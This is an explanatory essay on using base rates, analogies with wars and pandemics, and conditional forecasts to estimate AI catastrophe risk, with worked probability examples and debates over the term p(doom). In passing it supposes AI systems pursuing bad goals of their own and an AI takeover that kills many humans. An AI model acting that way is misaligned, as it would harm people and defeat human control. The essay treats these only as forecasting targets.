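# Base rates and analogies in reasoning about catastrophe: what wars and pandemics can tell us about the probability of AI disaster

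## What base rates and analogies are, and what people use them for when they discuss AI risk

A base rate is how often an event has happened among similar past cases. In arguments about risk, an analogy compares an event that nobody has seen with a familiar one, so that people can reason about the first as they would about the second. Insurers and military planners rely on both base rates and analogies. So do people who argue about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could kill a large part of humanity or take control of its future. No AI system has yet done either, so they use other kinds of events as their cases, often wars and pandemics.

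The argument reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Two weeks later, the economist Tim Harford asked in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) what a sensible estimate of such a risk would look like.

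### Terms that forecasters use

A credence is a person's degree of belief that something will happen, stated as a probability. Someone who looks at a grey sky and says there is a 70% chance of rain before lunch has stated a credence. Her neighbour, who has seen the radar, may put the chance at 20%, and both may have reasoned correctly from different information.

People often start with a base rate when they estimate a probability. If a commuter's train has left late on 30 of the last 100 working days, the base rate of late departure is 30%, which is a reasonable first estimate for tomorrow if the commuter knows nothing else about it.

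A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone takes a base rate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain the idea through car insurance. An insurer can't look up how often a particular driver will crash next year, so it looks at past accidents among similar drivers. It might start with everyone in her city, then narrow the group as it learns her age and the type of car she drives.

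Narrowing the class creates another problem. A 19-year-old who drives an old van in a quiet town is a teenage driver, a van driver and a resident of that town, and each group has a different accident rate. If the insurer matches every detail, the class contains only her and has no useful rate. The reference class problem is that an event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the data don't determine which one to use. For car insurance, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of past data might change an estimate by 20% or so, which insurers can tolerate. The problem is worse in politics. They quote Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for long studies of expert forecasting, on the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could classify a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international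 agreement, or a forced currency conversion.

Forecasters also distinguish an inside view, which is a forecast from the causes at work in a particular case, from an outside view, which is a forecast from the record of similar cases. A couple planning a new kitchen could take the inside view by adding up the days their builder has scheduled for plumbing, tiling and so on, and arrive at six weeks. They could also ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took and learn that eleven weeks was typical, which would be the outside view. They can combine the two by starting at eleven weeks and taking a little off because their builder is unusually good.

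The last distinction matters most when people can affect the result. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if somebody takes a stated action, or if a stated situation holds. An unconditional forecast already includes the uncertainty about what people will do. Say a student has a 90% chance of passing an exam if she revises and a 40% chance if she does not, and her flatmate thinks it 60% likely that she will revise. His unconditional forecast is

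0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%.

That number is fine for a bet, but the student wants to know how much revising would help her, and for that she needs the 90 and the 40.

The same calculation works for AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance of a global AI-related catastrophe, defined as one that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put this at 0.08% by 2030 if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. If, for simplicity, those are the only two possibilities, somebody who gives rapid progress a 25% chance gets an overall probability of 0.31%, and somebody who gives it a 75% chance gets 0.77%. Their totals differ by a factor of about two and a half, even though they agree on how dangerous AI would be in either case.

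### What p(doom) stands for

P(doom) is an informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. The notation comes from probability theory, in which P(A) is the probability of an event A. People often exchange p(doom) figures without defining "doom". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

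Three recent estimates give an idea of the spread. Hubinger's, given above, is over 10% for extinction within a decade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, answered a question about whether humans might be gone in ten years with "more than 50% that we don't have a decade", as reported in Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*. Hubinger and Soares are talking about much the same event and the same deadline, so the gap between them looks like a real disagreement. Amodei's 25% is harder to compare with their estimates because his phrase could cover disasters that leave most people alive and he gave no deadline. The figures alone therefore don't show whether he is more or less worried than Hubinger.

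A single person can give several of these numbers without contradiction. In the spring of 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led safety research at OpenAI, gave two estimates that both made newspaper headlines. He gave a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover that left many or most humans dead (Fortune, *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, 2023), and about a 50% chance that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

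The deadline can matter as much as the outcome. Harford describes a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They gave 8.5% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, including nuclear war and viruses. A speaker may also be assuming, without saying so, that somebody builds an AI far more capable than people. If she thinks doom is 40% likely given such a system, and the system itself is 50% likely this century, her p(doom) for the century is 40% if she assumes the system gets built and 20% if she doesn't (leaving other AI dangers aside).

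Some writers deal with this ambiguity by defining their terms at the start. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk" only for extinction by AI. Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts, as Harford retells it, goes further and is to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline, and wait. But if a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to check it. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook partly avoids this problem by also asking about much smaller harms, down to the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, which people can observe and might learn from about the larger risks. People can still disagree when the wording is exact. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts and practised forecasters answered the same question about extinction by 2100, and their estimates were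 still far apart at the end.

### Three jobs for a comparison with war or pandemic

People may compare AI to a war or a pandemic to argue that AI risk deserves priority, to supply a number, or to make a logical point. Each use requires the cases to be similar in a different way, and people who make the comparison for one purpose are often criticized for failing at another.

The best-known claim of priority dates from 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and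 Anthropic. A short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said the statement was meant to "open up discussion". The statement gave no probabilities. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that governments had managed to cooperate on nuclear risk and that he wanted the same level of effort for AI.

A person could sign that sentence and still believe that nuclear war is ten times as likely as extinction by AI. How much attention a danger deserves depends on its probability, its size and what the attention can achieve. Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. Probability still matters, though. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments have to set priorities and do not worry much about alien invasion, so the signatories were at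 least assuming that the risk from AI is well above the risk of alien invasion.

Headline writers changed the meaning of the sentence. The Center's own press release was titled "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and Engadget's headline, *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*, came even closer to a claim that the two dangers are equally large. Nothing in the text that people signed suggests that they are equally probable. The comparison may be a fair reason to put AI on a government's agenda, but it doesn't help anyone estimate a probability.

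Supplying a number takes more. The usual method is to count past disasters, turn the count into an annual rate, and carry the rate over. Imagine, purely for illustration, that historians find two events in the last thousand years that each killed a tenth of humanity. That is a rate of 0.2% a year. If the rate stays constant and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one such event in the next 25 years is

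1 − (1 − 0.002)²⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

The 4.9% is a forecast about wars and plagues. Applying it to AI assumes that AI catastrophes will occur about as often as catastrophic wars and pandemics have, and we cannot check this assumption with the arithmetic. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of step. They write that people have tried using accidents with mass deaths as a reference class, but that such accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

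Even if the rate did carry over, the claim of priority would still be open. A health ministry that accepted 4.9% for both AI and pandemics might reasonably spend far more on pandemics, because it knows what vaccines and surveillance do and knows much less about what its money would achieve against AI.

Analogies used to make a logical point need the least similarity between the cases. Some critics hold that AI catastrophe cannot have a probability because it depends on what people decide to do. One reply is that people ask whether a war will be won, or whether a new coronavirus will fill the hospitals, and those outcomes depend on decisions too. A general who gives his side a 60% chance of victory knows that his own orders will affect the result. If his estimate makes sense, then dependence on choices does not by itself rule out a probability. One sound counterexample is enough to show this,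 so wars need not resemble AI catastrophe in their causes or frequency.

People have also used nuclear war to answer a related objection, that an event without precedent cannot have a meaningful probability. Rob Wiblin, of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, met people who concluded from this that the chance of a total nuclear war in the next hundred years must be 50/50. He recommends asking them for several probabilities at once. Someone who answers 50/50 for the next hundred years has the same grounds for answering 50/50 for the next fifty, and both answers can be right only if there is no risk in the second fifty years. So some estimates are worse than others even when an event has no precedent. But winning this argument teaches a person nothing about how likely nuclear war is, let alone an AI catastrophe, and the general's 60% is equally useless as an estimate for AI.

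Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, also used war as an analogy in a 2023 talk. She observed that people often find AI risk abstract, and compared this to calling World War II abstract in 1935 because it had not happened yet. Her point was that an event can seem abstract beforehand and still be specific and concrete if it comes. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a danger because it is hard to picture, but it gives no reason to expect the danger. The comparison is also persuasive partly because we know World War II happened, and someone in 1935 could have said the same about a war that never came. Grace used it only to address the concern about abstraction. She based her estimate in the talk on the inside view, guessing, for example, how many AI systems would act on goals of their own and how many of those goals would be bad.

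People who accept all these definitions still disagree about whether a single probability is useful when the outcome depends on what they do, or whether they should give a separate probability for each course of action. They also disagree about whether any past events are similar enough to an AI catastrophe to supply a base rate. If all the matches are poor, some would use several together and others would use none.

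## The view that an outcome people can change still has a probability

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen interviews himself about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He believes it could end humanity and that the risk is large enough to take very seriously. But when his imaginary interviewer asks for his probability of doom, he calls the concept "badly misleading", because the outcome depends on choices people can still make. He was frustrated that people at AI companies used the term as if their own choices didn't matter.

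A commenter on LessWrong, a web forum where AI risk is a regular subject, liked much of the essay but disagreed with this part. The commenter replied that humanity's ability to affect an outcome doesn't make it a mistake to assign it a probability. The earlier examples of the war and the new coronavirus come from that comment.

### The reply as an argument

With its steps written out, the reply runs as follows:

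1. Whether a country wins a war, and whether an epidemic overwhelms its hospitals, depend heavily on what people choose to do.
2. It is reasonable to hold credences about these outcomes, and people can put those credences to use.
3. So an outcome can depend heavily on people's choices and still be something about which it is reasonable to hold a credence. (This follows from 1 and 2.)
4. Nielsen's reason for rejecting p(doom) is that the outcome depends on people's choices.
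5. So his reason is not enough, by itself, to reject p(doom). (This follows from 3 and 4.)

Few people would dispute the first premise. The argument depends more on the second, and a sceptic might say that generals and health ministers only imagine that their credences help them. That objection is harder to make about elections. An election result consists entirely of people's choices, yet forecasters give odds on elections and campaigns plan around those odds. In a 2026 discussion on the same forum, a critic of p(doom) considered this comparison and said that betting markets on politics were a great improvement on ordinary punditry.

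The same critic gave an even simpler example, asking for the probability that you will say "Zimbabwe" out loud in the next minute. The critic argued that you should decide whether to say it rather than forecast whether you will. One reader replied that the chance was close to zero, because the reader was typing alone in a room, had no reason to speak and didn't plan to. The critic then agreed that people can have a probability for something largely under their own control, but still worried that a forecast may distract them from the fact that they control it.

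The fourth premise is a little unfair to Nielsen. When he called p(doom) misleading, he was objecting to how using the concept affects people's thinking, and someone could accept the whole argument and still share that objection. Another forum member objected that AI could turn out in many more ways than victory or defeat. That may be a reason to word the question more carefully, but it doesn't affect the step from wars and epidemics to the third line.

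### How a forecast takes choices into account

A forecaster who wants a single number for an outcome that people can change starts by listing the things they might do. The courses of action on her list must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility. For each action *a* she estimates two things: the probability that people take it, and the probability of disaster if they do. She multiplies the two and adds up the results:

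P(disaster) = Σₐ P(a) × P(disaster | a).

The vertical bar means "given that", and Σₐ means "add this up over every action on the list". This formula is the law of total probability. The flatmate used it, with revising and not revising as the two actions, to work out that the student had a 70% chance of passing her exam.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that governments take strong action on AI. She puts the risk of disaster at 5% if they do and 50% if they don't. Her unconditional forecast is

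0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 50% = 2% + 30% = 32%.

In this example people's choices change the risk tenfold, and the forecaster can still state a total. She can also update it when she learns more about what they are likely to choose. If treaty talks go well and she raises the chance of strong action to 70%, her forecast falls to 18.5%. She knows in advance that once governments decide, her forecast will be either 5% or 50%, and she can use this to check her consistency. A 40% chance of a 5% forecast and a 60% chance of a 50% forecast average out at 32%, which is her current forecast. That figure describes what she should expect while she doesn't know which course governments will take, although no course of action carries a 32% risk.

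Some p(doom) figures include a political forecast of this sort. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, an online post that argues for asking people their p(doom), gives the writer's own as about 80%. Most of the other 20% comes from the possibility that the US government stops everyone on the planet from building superintelligence until somebody knows how to do it safely. A small part comes from the possibility that the writer is wrong about everything. If the split were 15 points and 5 points, for illustration, the writer would think a successful government intervention 15% likely, and the risk without one would be 80 out of 85, or about 94%. A reader who thought such an intervention much more likely could share all the writer's beliefs about the technology and still give a far lower p(doom).

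A forum member who answered Nielsen's objection gave two figures that we can analyze in a similar way. This person put the chance of any human being alive in a hundred years at 7%, and said it would rise to 98% if all AI research magically stopped. If a real halt would work as well as the magical one, this person can think a halt is at most about 7% likely, even assuming humanity has no chance without one, since 0.07 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.071. Together, the figures imply that this person is very pessimistic about politics producing a halt but quite optimistic about what a halt would achieve.

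But the formula can't tell us whether the inputs are any good. A second forecaster might think that strong action is 80% likely, and that the risk is 1% with it and 10% without it. His total is 2.8%, less than a tenth of the first forecaster's 32%, and he has made no mistake in the arithmetic either. Both sets of credences are coherent, which means that they fit together according to the rules of probability. The comparison with wars and hospitals shows that credences about changeable outcomes can be coherent and useful, but not that anyone's number for AI is accurate. The writer with the 80% figure admits to being poorly calibrated on such questions. (A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.)

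### Who needs the unconditional number

Even when the inputs are this uncertain, the total is useful to the many people who have to make plans before they know what the government will do. A government choosing between the two courses of action could use just the 5% and the 50%.

Suppose a hospital manager in the first weeks of an epidemic has to decide this week whether to spend £1 million on a temporary ward. The ward would prevent £4 million worth of harm if the hospitals overflow and would be useless if they don't, so it is worth building if the chance of an overflow is above 25%. That chance is 5% if the city council closes the schools and 50% if it keeps them open. The manager has no say in the council's decision, but she can't make her own without estimating how likely closure is. If she thinks it is 40% likely, the overall chance of an overflow is 32%, the ward prevents £1.28 million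 worth of harm on average, and she should build it. The council needs the two separate probabilities because it is choosing whether to close the schools.

People make similar decisions about AI when they choose a career or give to charity. One forum member wrote that a p(doom) below 20% would lead to very different actions, because the main obstacles to a good outcome would be different. This is a reasonable use for a rough number, since the forecaster only needs to know whether her estimate is above or below 20%.

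Others use the number to start a conversation. *In partial defence of p(doom)* describes how its writer uses it when meeting someone who works on AI at a leading company. If that person says 80%, the two of them can go straight to what people in such jobs ought to do. If the answer is under 1%, the writer concludes that the person probably doesn't know the arguments, and may try to explain them. That seems hasty, since someone can know the arguments well and find them weak. But the answer would still show where they disagree, and the post recommends following it with "why?". The post acknowledges that the number is not very useful between two people who already know the basics, and that they would do better to discuss how the world might survive.

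The host of an online debate series about AI risk made a similar case in the 2026 discussion. He thought that asking for p(doom) may give only about one bit of information, roughly the answer to one yes-or-no question, but an important one. Over a third of his guests had either disputed the idea of giving a probability or given one far outside the 10% to 90% range. In one debate the two sides gave figures above 90% and below 0.1%, and he believed this explained their disagreement about policy. It may well have, although someone who dislikes regulation for other reasons also has a motive to settle on a low number.

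### How much one person can change

People sometimes put Nielsen's objection more personally, saying that it makes no sense to give a probability for something that depends on your own actions. One participant in the 2026 discussion had made this argument to people in person, and they asked whether the participant really expected to shift the chance of the world ending by more than a couple of percent. The participant admitted that this was a pretty good reply. Another participant guessed that their own best and worst possible conduct would change that chance by less than 0.01 percentage points.

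The 32% example shows why the effect is usually so small. Suppose a campaigner works for years and raises the chance of strong government action from 40% to 40.1%, a remarkable achievement for one person. The risk of disaster falls from 32% to 31.955%. To lower it by two percentage points, she would have to raise the chance of strong action by over four. For nearly everyone, then, the forecast is about the same whatever they do. They can treat everyone else's choices as facts to predict, much as the hospital manager does with the council.

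The campaigner's effect is too small to change the forecast much, but it may still be the most important thing she ever does. If the disaster would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive, reducing its probability by 0.045 percentage points saves 3.6 million lives on average, by the same arithmetic that Gowers applied to mathematicians.

The argument is weakest for people with a lot of power. A president who could order strong action on her own would be choosing between a 5% risk and a 50% risk. If she announced a 32% risk, she would be forecasting her own decision as though somebody else were going to make it. Nielsen was complaining about people at AI companies, and a few of them may be closer to the president's position than to the campaigner's, though an ordinary engineer probably isn't.

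Some participants also thought that the argument counts a person's influence too narrowly. They said that people who reason in similar ways tend to reach similar decisions, so each person should ask what would happen if everyone like her acted. If a hundred campaigners each added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of strong action, and their efforts added up, the chance would rise from 40% to 50% and the risk would fall from 32% to 27.5%. Others doubted that one person's decision is so closely tied to anyone else's. Even if it is, the campaigner would still need a probability for what everyone outside her group will do.

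### Expecting to lose and trying to win

One participant in the 2026 discussion argued that people can have a high p(doom) and still try to prevent disaster, although a high estimate can sound like a decision to give up. The participant imagined the captain of a high school football team in an exhibition game against top professionals. The captain should try hard to win and look for unusual strategies, but even then, he would be foolish to expect to win. The participant explained that "optimistic" can describe either a forecast or a way of acting, and that good leaders are honest about a plan's chances and keep looking for a better plan.

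Suppose the team has a 1% chance of winning if it plays its usual game and a 4% chance if it gambles on trick plays. The captain should choose the trick plays, because they make victory four times as likely, but he should still think that defeat is 96% likely. Knowing the odds also helps him choose, since a captain who believed that the teams were evenly matched would see little reason to gamble.

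The participant conceded that most people confuse a forecast with a decision, so talking about forecasts may be bad public messaging. A captain who tells his teammates they have a 4% chance of winning may make them play worse. His estimate was still correct when he made it, but he might have been wiser to keep it to himself.

The commenter who compared AI to a war was more worried about people who put the chance of doom too low. In the commenter's view, many people feel that things could go wrong but will probably be fine, so they keep advancing AI at their companies, or building status and influence, and avoid anything drastic that might get them ridiculed. The commenter thought something like this attitude might be justified if the true chance of doom were 5% and it would take a run of bad luck and mistakes to bring it about, but not if doom were the default and people could avoid it only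 by working very hard and coordinating well.

This is a good reason to care whether the number is right, but not to prefer a high one. Even the 5% case is disputed, because some people on the forum think a 1% chance of losing everyone would justify dropping everything else. People who give a high number can also use it as an excuse for not acting. Nielsen had watched people at AI companies talk about doom as if it were out of their hands, whereas the commenter had seen people relax because they thought it unlikely. Both were reporting impressions of people they had met or read, and neither gave a count of how often each reaction occurs.

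## The view that a single probability hides the choice

Nielsen could accept that p(doom) follows the rules of probability and still want people to stop using it, because he considers it a "conceptual hazard", a concept that can lead people into mistakes simply because they use it. He thinks humanity could make choices that lead almost inevitably to doom within decades, possibly without superintelligence, since nuclear weapons or engineered viruses might be enough. Humanity could also make choices that leave doom extremely unlikely, and the task is to work out which choices lead to which outcome. The mistake he kept seeing at AI companies was fatalism. An engineer who says his p(doom) is 20%, and then goes back to making the company's model more capable, is treating the risk as something his own work doesn't affect.

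Nielsen thinks people mostly use p(doom) as marketing. When a respected person announces a high or low number, listeners may stop and ask why. But he expects a concept that is good for marketing and bad for understanding to spread confusion and eventually lead people to take the wrong collective action.

Nielsen's belief that choices matter comes partly from experience. Growing up, he worried about nuclear war, the ozone hole and overpopulation, and in his twenties he noticed that many of the direst predictions hadn't come true. Some needed more time, but in other cases people had dealt with the problem, as the Montreal Protocol largely did with the ozone hole. Someone who in 1985 gave a single probability for the loss of the ozone layer would have been combining a judgement about chemistry with a guess about diplomacy, which was the part people could influence. Nielsen is less hopeful about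 AI, where he thinks the problem is rapidly getting worse.

But he makes forecasts about human choices too. He thinks people are likely to build superintelligence within three decades, perhaps much sooner, unless a disaster or a major effort to slow down prevents it. That outcome depends on choices just as doom does, but he states which choices he is assuming, so a reader can see what would have to change. His objection is therefore much stronger against a p(doom) given alone than against one given with its assumptions.

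A defender of p(doom) can also doubt that the number makes people fatalistic. *In partial defence of p(doom)* admits that people copy one another's estimates and may keep quiet about a belief nobody around them shares, but it argues that the copying would happen even if nobody stated a probability. The same may be true of fatalism, since an engineer can say "we're all doomed" without giving a figure. Still, the post concludes that the term isn't particularly worth spreading, which concedes much of Nielsen's complaint.

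### A low number from someone who expects caution

The critic of p(doom) in the 2026 discussion, who asked about saying "Zimbabwe", had met people whose p(doom) was low because they thought charging ahead would obviously be extremely dangerous. They expected humanity to slow down and work things out for that reason. The critic complained that listeners will take such a low number to mean the opposite of what these people believe.

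The forecaster from the last section put the risk of disaster at 5% if governments take strong action and 50% if they don't. Suppose she becomes almost certain that they will act, and raises the chance of strong action to 95%. Adding up the two cases as before gives

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 50% = 4.75% + 2.5% = 7.25%.

Her p(doom) is now 7.25%, although she still thinks the risk without strong action is 50%. A colleague who considers AI fairly safe could arrive at the same figure by putting the risk at 5% with strong action and 8.75% without it, and the chance of strong action at 40%. She believes strong action would remove 45 percentage points of risk, while he believes it would remove fewer than four. They would give a minister very different advice, but the minister couldn't tell that from their p(doom) figures alone.

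The minister might even make her forecast wrong. If officials hear "7%", decide the danger is small and drop their plans, the chance of strong action might fall back to 40%, and the risk would rise to 32%.

Some people reason like this forecaster. One forum member expected doom if people made only small efforts to avoid it, but expected substantial efforts and so put the chance at roughly 20 to 30%. Liron Shapira asked Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for his p(doom) in *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a 2025 episode of Shapira's online debate series. Harms replied that he disliked the term because humanity controls its own fate and probability is the wrong tool for a situation we have power over. When Shapira pressed him, he gave 80 to 95% on the condition that the world keeps charging ahead, and he insisted that the condition was important.

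Shapira's figure was 50%, and he explained that it already combined futures with and without a pause. If he put the risk at 90% without a pause and 10% with one, and thought a pause as likely as not, he would get 50%. So the two men may not disagree about the technology. Harms urged him not to combine everything into a single number.

People can also cause confusion by leaving out a condition they have in mind. One participant in the 2026 discussion suspected that many people's p(doom) is the risk if nobody reacts to the danger. Someone who hears "50%" may then think the speaker has allowed for treaties and regulation and has little faith in them.

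The 7% figure can still be a good forecast for somebody who has to plan around what governments will do. A listener who is unsure can ask what the forecaster assumed, but people often see these figures in headlines, where they can't ask.

### Asking for a policy instead

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known people warning of extinction by AI, also wants people to stop trading p(doom) figures. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a forum post, reproduces his reasons. He thinks people should want to know the risk conditional on an action. Two people with the same number may also have wildly different ideas of how things work, he argues, and most people lack the training in calibration to state such a number meaningfully. He also thinks people use the number socially, like an astrological sign. He suggests asking instead for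 the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction".

Asking this question can reveal what a total leaves out. The forecaster might answer "strong action" both when her total is 32% and when it is 7%, because only her opinion of governments has changed. Her colleague might answer that no policy is needed. One commenter on the post had found that discussing policies also helps people agree. An argument about the value of free speech had made no progress until the commenter described the social media mechanisms they wanted, and the two people then quickly agreed on what to do. This is a single anecdote, and people can support the same policy for opposite reasons.

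Other commenters found the question hard to answer. One asked whose policy Yudkowsky had in mind, since a United Nations treaty is very different from a rule made by American regulators or a plan adopted by the leading researchers. The same commenter asked why it had to be one policy when several weak ones might be enough together, but "do all of these" is also a policy. The word "necessary" is a bigger problem, because if either of two treaties would be enough, neither is necessary. It would be better to ask only for a minimal policy that is sufficient.

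The word "prevent" also brings back the question of probability. One commenter couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky would accept a policy that left a 10% risk of extinction or only one that left a 1% risk. Another found this needlessly intellectual. If someone asks what it would take to fix a door, we say that it needs a new hinge, and nobody objects that a new hinge only has a certain probability of working. A third commenter compared the question to asking in 1875, 1920 or 1945 for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France in the next fifty years. No policy could have guaranteed that, and this commenter would rather have asked which policies best support peace, and how. The war seems a better comparison for AI than the door, because an AI policy has to work on people who may resist it or cheat.

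One suggestion is to ask instead which policy would keep the risk from AI no higher than about the background risk of nuclear war. This question is clearer, but answering it still requires a probability for each danger. People who have to plan around governments also need to know whether governments are likely to adopt the policy, and they could not learn that even from a perfect answer.

The critic in the 2026 discussion preferred to ask people what had changed their minds. In the critic's example, an imaginary pessimist thinks extinction in his lifetime is 99 times as likely as survival, then learns about a promising technique for making AI safe and now thinks it only 9 times as likely. His p(doom) is still 90%, from which you learn mainly that he is pessimistic. If you ask how he has updated, you learn that he has found evidence favouring survival by a factor of 11 (99 ÷ 9). You can apply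 that factor to your own odds if you trust his judgement of the technique. From even odds, you would move to 1 chance of extinction in 12, or about 8%.

### Predicting a choice while making it

The critic argued about "Zimbabwe" that forecasting is a job for spectators. The critic compared a forecaster to a wizard, who is right because he has discovered how things are, and a decision-maker to a king, who is right because he has decided how they will be.

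Philosophers have long argued over a stricter claim. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes the dispute over whether someone who thinks she could still choose an act can also give a probability that she will. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning that she cannot rationally give such a probability while she is making up her mind.

Spohn argued that such a credence would play no part in the decision. The student with the exam can decide whether to revise from her chances of passing with and without revision, how much she wants to pass, and how much she dislikes revising. Her flatmate's 60% credence that she will revise doesn't help her decide.

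Another argument concerns bets, because some philosophers measure a credence by the odds at which a person would bet. Suppose you are choosing between tea and coffee, and tea is worth 50p more to you. A friend offers you a bet that costs 20p and pays out 40p if you choose coffee. You would gain 20p but lose the tea, so you decline. She then offers the same odds with a stake of £20 and a payout of £40. You take this bet, choose coffee and gain £20. The odds were identical, so your answers depended on how much you stood to gain and can't be used to measure how likely you thought you were to choose coffee.

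Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, examines both arguments and concludes that deliberating about a choice need not rule out forecasting it. One natural answer to the betting argument is that a bet is a poor way to measure the probability you assign to your own choice, because the bet changes that probability. If you have chosen tea nearly every morning for ten years, you have good evidence about what you will choose this morning, whether or not anyone offers you a bet. Levi was not persuaded, and defended the thesis again in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, an essay for Rabinowicz's sixtieth birthday.

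The philosopher James Joyce takes a position between the two. In *Levi on causal decision theory* he agrees that beliefs about your own act don't help justify it, but he thinks they are needed to explain how you come to act. For example, a student who sees herself as free to revise tonight has to believe that deciding to revise will cause her to do it. Joyce also argues that beliefs about your own decisions are self-fulfilling, which would explain why they seem so odd. When the student concludes "I'm going to revise tonight", she may be forecasting and deciding at once.

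Alan Hájek rejects the thesis in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016). He answers arguments for it from agency, vacuity, betting and decision theory, and suggests several theoretical uses for credences about one's own options. On Vavova's summary, he argues that the thesis conflicts with mainstream commitments in epistemology and decision theory and has absurd consequences. It would be strange if a woman who was 99% sure that she would marry her fiancé lost this credence each time she thought it over. Part of the dispute may be about what "credence" means. People plainly have credences about their own choices if the word covers any degree of confidence, but the thesis is more plausible if a credence must be an estimate reached as an outside observer would reach it.

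Even if Spohn and Levi are right, their thesis doesn't easily extend from one person to humanity. A member of a 401-seat parliament who is still deciding how to vote can estimate whether a bill will pass by forecasting how the other 400 members will vote. The result would be up to her only if they were evenly split. Harms says that we control our fate "at least as a species", but a species does not deliberate as a person does. Companies, legislators and voters will decide what happens with AI, and each has to guess what the others will do. At most, the thesis rules out certain credences for a few people who are close to having a casting vote, and only while they are deciding.

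The critic's argument works better for small groups deciding something together. Governments negotiating a treaty help determine whether the talks succeed, so if one of them announces that the talks will probably fail, the others will reasonably wonder whether it intends to walk out.

### When publishing a forecast changes the outcome

The critic illustrated this problem with a marriage. A husband tells his wife that he sees an 8% chance of divorce within five years. She takes this as a sign that he doesn't believe in the marriage and answers with 14%. He raises his estimate, she raises hers, and they continue until they divorce. Each of them may have revised sensibly after hearing the other. The critic thought the husband would do better to ask his wife whether she also wants to be married, or to talk with her about what might go wrong.

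Two papers from 1954 worked out when a published forecast can be correct even though people react to it. *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, by the social scientist Herbert Simon, considered voters who switch to the expected winner or loser after reading a poll. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, considered producers who respond to a price forecast. If an official predicts a high price for wheat, farmers plant more and the price falls.

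Both papers found that a correct public forecast can still exist. A graph shows why. Its horizontal axis is the published forecast and its vertical axis is the resulting vote share, both from 0 to 100%. A forecast comes true wherever the curve meets the diagonal line on which the two are equal. The curve can't be below the diagonal at the left edge or above it at the right edge, so if voters respond without sudden jumps, it has to meet the diagonal somewhere. Mathematicians call such a point a fixed point.

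Now suppose that the risk of an AI disaster responds to a published forecast *f* in this way:

risk = 0.6 − 0.5 × *f*.

If the forecaster publishes 60%, people get frightened and act, and the risk falls to 30%. If she then publishes 30%, they relax a little and the risk rises to 45%. The only forecast that matches the resulting risk is 40%, the solution to *f* = 0.6 − 0.5 × *f*. She can therefore publish an accurate forecast if she knows how people will respond. If she overestimates how much they will listen, and the true multiplier is 0.2 instead of 0.5, she will publish 40% and the risk will be 52%.

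An accurate forecast isn't necessarily the safest one either. With the original equation, publishing 100% would reduce the risk to 10%, so a forecaster who cares only about preventing disaster has a reason to exaggerate. Once readers suspect her of exaggerating, they will probably stop responding as the equation assumes.

If people's response to a forecast jumps suddenly at some level, there may be no forecast that would be accurate once published. Suppose governments act only if the published risk is at least 30%, and the true risk is 10% if they act and 70% if they don't. A forecast below 30% leads to a risk of 70%, and a forecast of 30% or more leads to a risk of 10%, so whatever the forecaster publishes will be wrong.

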